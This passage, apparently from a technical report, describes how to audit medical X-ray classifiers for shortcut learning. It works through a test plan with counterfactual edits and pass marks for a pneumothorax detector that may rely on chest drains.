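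However, performance fell on one make and rose on the other, so a method could achieve a high correlation just by telling the two makes apart. Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently the two tests order each pair of classifiers, was only 0.49. Of the 153 pairs, 81 combine a classifier from one group with a classifier from the other. Ordering those correctly and the rest at random would give a τ of 81/153, or 0.53, on average. The generated images seem to have predicted which machine would lower performance, but not which classifiers it would affect least. For changes of recorded sex, τ was higher, at 0.70.

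### Published audit frameworks

A benchmark can help an auditor choose a method, but it can't show which failures matter in a particular clinic. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, describe a five-stage process for identifying them. The auditor defines the intended use and impact, maps the possible failures, collects documents and data, tests the system, and then decides what to change. To rank the failures, the auditor scores each one for severity and likelihood, and sometimes for how easily staff would notice it.

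The framework counts a correct answer as an error if a clearly flawed process produced it, because such a process is likely to cause mistakes later. For example, a pneumothorax detector's correct answer would count as an error if it was based on the patient's chest drain.

In an audit of a hip fracture detector, reviewers noticed that abnormal bones and joints were common among its mistakes. They then labelled every case with these abnormalities and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall. Liu and colleagues recommend treating such subgroup results as leads to confirm in a larger sample, because the groups are small and an auditor who checks many of them will find some differences by chance.

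Other frameworks automate parts of the work. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) presents a method for examining a dataset before anyone audits the model. It looks for attributes that are both related to the label and detectable in the data, which a model could learn as shortcuts. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that Johns Hopkins researchers worked with the FDA to develop a tool for finding dataset bias.

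*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) uses a language model to gather information about a hospital's machines and patients, then select from 22 image alterations. Its examples include compression artefacts and small rotations, which test a model's robustness more than its dependence on a drain.

### A plan for a pneumothorax detector

Suppose a developer has a detector that answers yes or no at a fixed threshold. Before anyone runs it, radiologists write down what should affect its answer.

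- The detector should use the edge of the collapsed lung and the missing lung texture beyond it.
- It should ignore chest drains, ECG leads, side markers, hospital text and the make of the machine.
- The radiologists may disagree about air under the skin, which can accompany a pneumothorax or its treatment, and about the bedside view, which is more common in sicker patients.

The developer records the effect of the disputed cues but sets no pass mark for them. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* likewise does not treat a dependence as an error in itself, because a background cue may be clinically meaningful in one case and overused in another.

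Two radiologists then label pneumothorax and drains in every test image, including images of patients without a pneumothorax. Automatic labels are too unreliable for this. The drain classifier that Kina and Petersen used had an AUROC of only 0.84 on 60 images. Drain labels also help to interpret other performance gaps. Olesen et al. (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, point out that reliance on drains can explain gaps between men and women.

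The developer also has to choose how many patients to test. If an edit changes the answer in a fraction r of patients, the probability of seeing no change in n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.05 and n = 59, this is about 0.05. If removing the drain changes the answer in none of 59 patients, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 patients with no changes. The calculation assumes one image per patient and applies only to patients like those tested.

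A rule that allows no changes often fails good detectors. With 59 patients, a detector with a true change rate of 1% would pass only 55% of the time. Testing 181 patients and allowing up to four changes gives the same confidence, and this detector would pass 96% of the time. The plan uses the 181-patient rule for edits that shouldn't matter.

| Test | X-rays | Expected answer | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
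| No edit | 150 with a pneumothorax and no drain | Yes | At least 130 yes |
| Erase the drain | 181 with a pneumothorax and a drain, answered yes | Still yes | At most 4 changes |
| Add a drain | 181 with neither, answered no | Still no | At most 4 changes |
| Erase markers and text | 181 drawn from the other rows | Unchanged | At most 4 changes |
| Replace the collapsed lung with healthy lung and leave the drain | 150 with a pneumothorax and a drain, answered yes | No | At least 130 no |

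With the mark at 130 out of 150, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is just above 80%. Several rows can share images, so the plan needs about 550 patients if the detector is right about 90% of the time, and more if the radiologists reject some edits. They have to confirm that each edit made only the intended change, which is likely to be hardest in the last row.

When the detector fails a test, the developer needs a control, such as an edit that should not change the output, to show that the drain was responsible. Before relying on a pass, the developer also needs evidence that the test can detect reliance on the drain. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes training classifiers on datasets with increasingly strong shortcuts and checking that flipping the cue has a larger effect on the more biased classifiers. The developer can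 train a copy of the detector on data in which drains almost always accompany a pneumothorax. If that copy also passes, the edits are too weak to reveal the shortcut.

Suppose the detector gives these results:

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated patients | 133 of 150 yes | Pass |
| Erase the drain | 3 of 181 change | Pass |
| Add a drain | 22 of 181 change | Fail |
| Erase markers and text | 1 of 181 changes | Pass |
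| Replace the collapsed lung | 118 of 150 no | Fail |

If the control edit changes only 2 of the 181 answers, most of the 22 changes are due to the drain. In some patients, the detector gives a positive result if it finds either a pneumothorax or a drain. When a patient has both, erasing the drain leaves the pneumothorax, so the result stays positive and that test alone would have missed the detector's reliance on the drain.

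This detector is fairly safe for untreated patients, but in patients whose lung has re-expanded, a false alarm could delay removal of the drain. The developer could retrain the detector or exclude patients with drains from its intended use. Staff can easily apply that restriction because they know who has a drain.

Attribution maps, clustering and ablation come before this table in the plan and have no pass marks. They are used to look for cues that the radiologists left off their list, and each plausible cue becomes another row in the table.

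A good detector can still fail a plan with five pass marks. If its true rate of change is 1% in the three tests where nothing should change, and it is right 90% of the time in the other two, it has about a 77% chance of passing all five, assuming the results are independent. A developer might want to repeat a narrowly failed test on new patients, but the reviewer should see every attempt, since almost any detector will eventually pass if the test is repeated enough times.

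### When the weights are closed

A hospital can run every test in the table on a commercial product if it can submit edited X-rays and receive answers. Liu and colleagues call this a black-box audit. They think it provides most of the benefit of having the code and weights, and they want developers to make it possible. The hospital should ask for scores as well as yes-or-no answers, because a drain may raise many scores without pushing them over the threshold.

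The developer has to either run the tests that need the model's weights or give an outside laboratory confidential access to the weights. If the developer runs the tests, the reviewer can choose the cases and controls and ask for the code. Tools such as *ShortKit-ML* are an intermediate option because they work from a model's representations, which the developer can supply without the weights.

Studying an open model is a poor substitute for testing the closed model itself. Janizek and colleagues wanted to explain why worked examples in the prompt improved ChatGPT-4o's performance on dark skin and worsened it on light skin. Their method needs gradients, which ChatGPT-4o doesn't expose, so they studied OpenFlamingo, an open model that showed a similar pattern. Their finding about ink marks gives auditors a reason to test ChatGPT-4o with painted dots, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT-4o uses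 the ink.

### After a model update

Retraining can change what a model uses even if its accuracy stays the same, so the developer should rerun every test in the table with the same pass marks. The developer can reuse the labels and edited images but needs new probes, erased directions and lists of important attention heads, because the existing ones describe the old weights. If only the threshold has changed, the developer can recalculate the model's answers from stored scores, although some edits that didn't change the answer at the old threshold may change it at the new one.

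A hospital may need to retest an unchanged model after buying a new X-ray machine or switching to another type of drain. *State of the AI* describes a radiology group that began deploying its own algorithms in 2019 and started writing a monitoring plan for each one in 2024. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance level and immediately stopping use of the system if it falls below that level. A hospital could set such a limit for sensitivity in patients without drains, as long as someone keeps labelling a sample of them.

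### Training to pass a known test

A developer who knows the test can train the detector on X-rays from which the same editor has erased the drains. The detector may then learn to ignore drains in general, as intended, or only drains as this editor draws them. It may also learn to recognise edited images and treat them differently. The same doubt applies to the shortcut test Cooke and colleagues ran on the model they had trained with edited X-rays.

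A model can also replace one shortcut with another. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* reports that removing one misleading cue only made the detector rely on the next. A pneumothorax detector that no longer responds to drains might respond to the dressing that holds the drain in place, and it would still pass every test in the table that edits only the drain.

Reviewers can make this harder by publishing the types of test but keeping the patients and the editing software secret. Bissoto and colleagues did something similar when they retrained their model to do better on the group with many pacemakers. They used only group membership for training and saved the pacemaker labels for the final test, where balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With only 200 labelled images, that gain could be partly chance.

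Real images are the best protection because they contain no traces of editing. The test on untreated patients already uses them. To test the drain itself, a reviewer could collect pairs of X-rays taken shortly before and after staff removed it, and keep the pairs in which radiologists agree that the lung looks the same. The dressing may change along with the drain, but a detector that has only learned to recognise edited images would have no advantage on these pairs.
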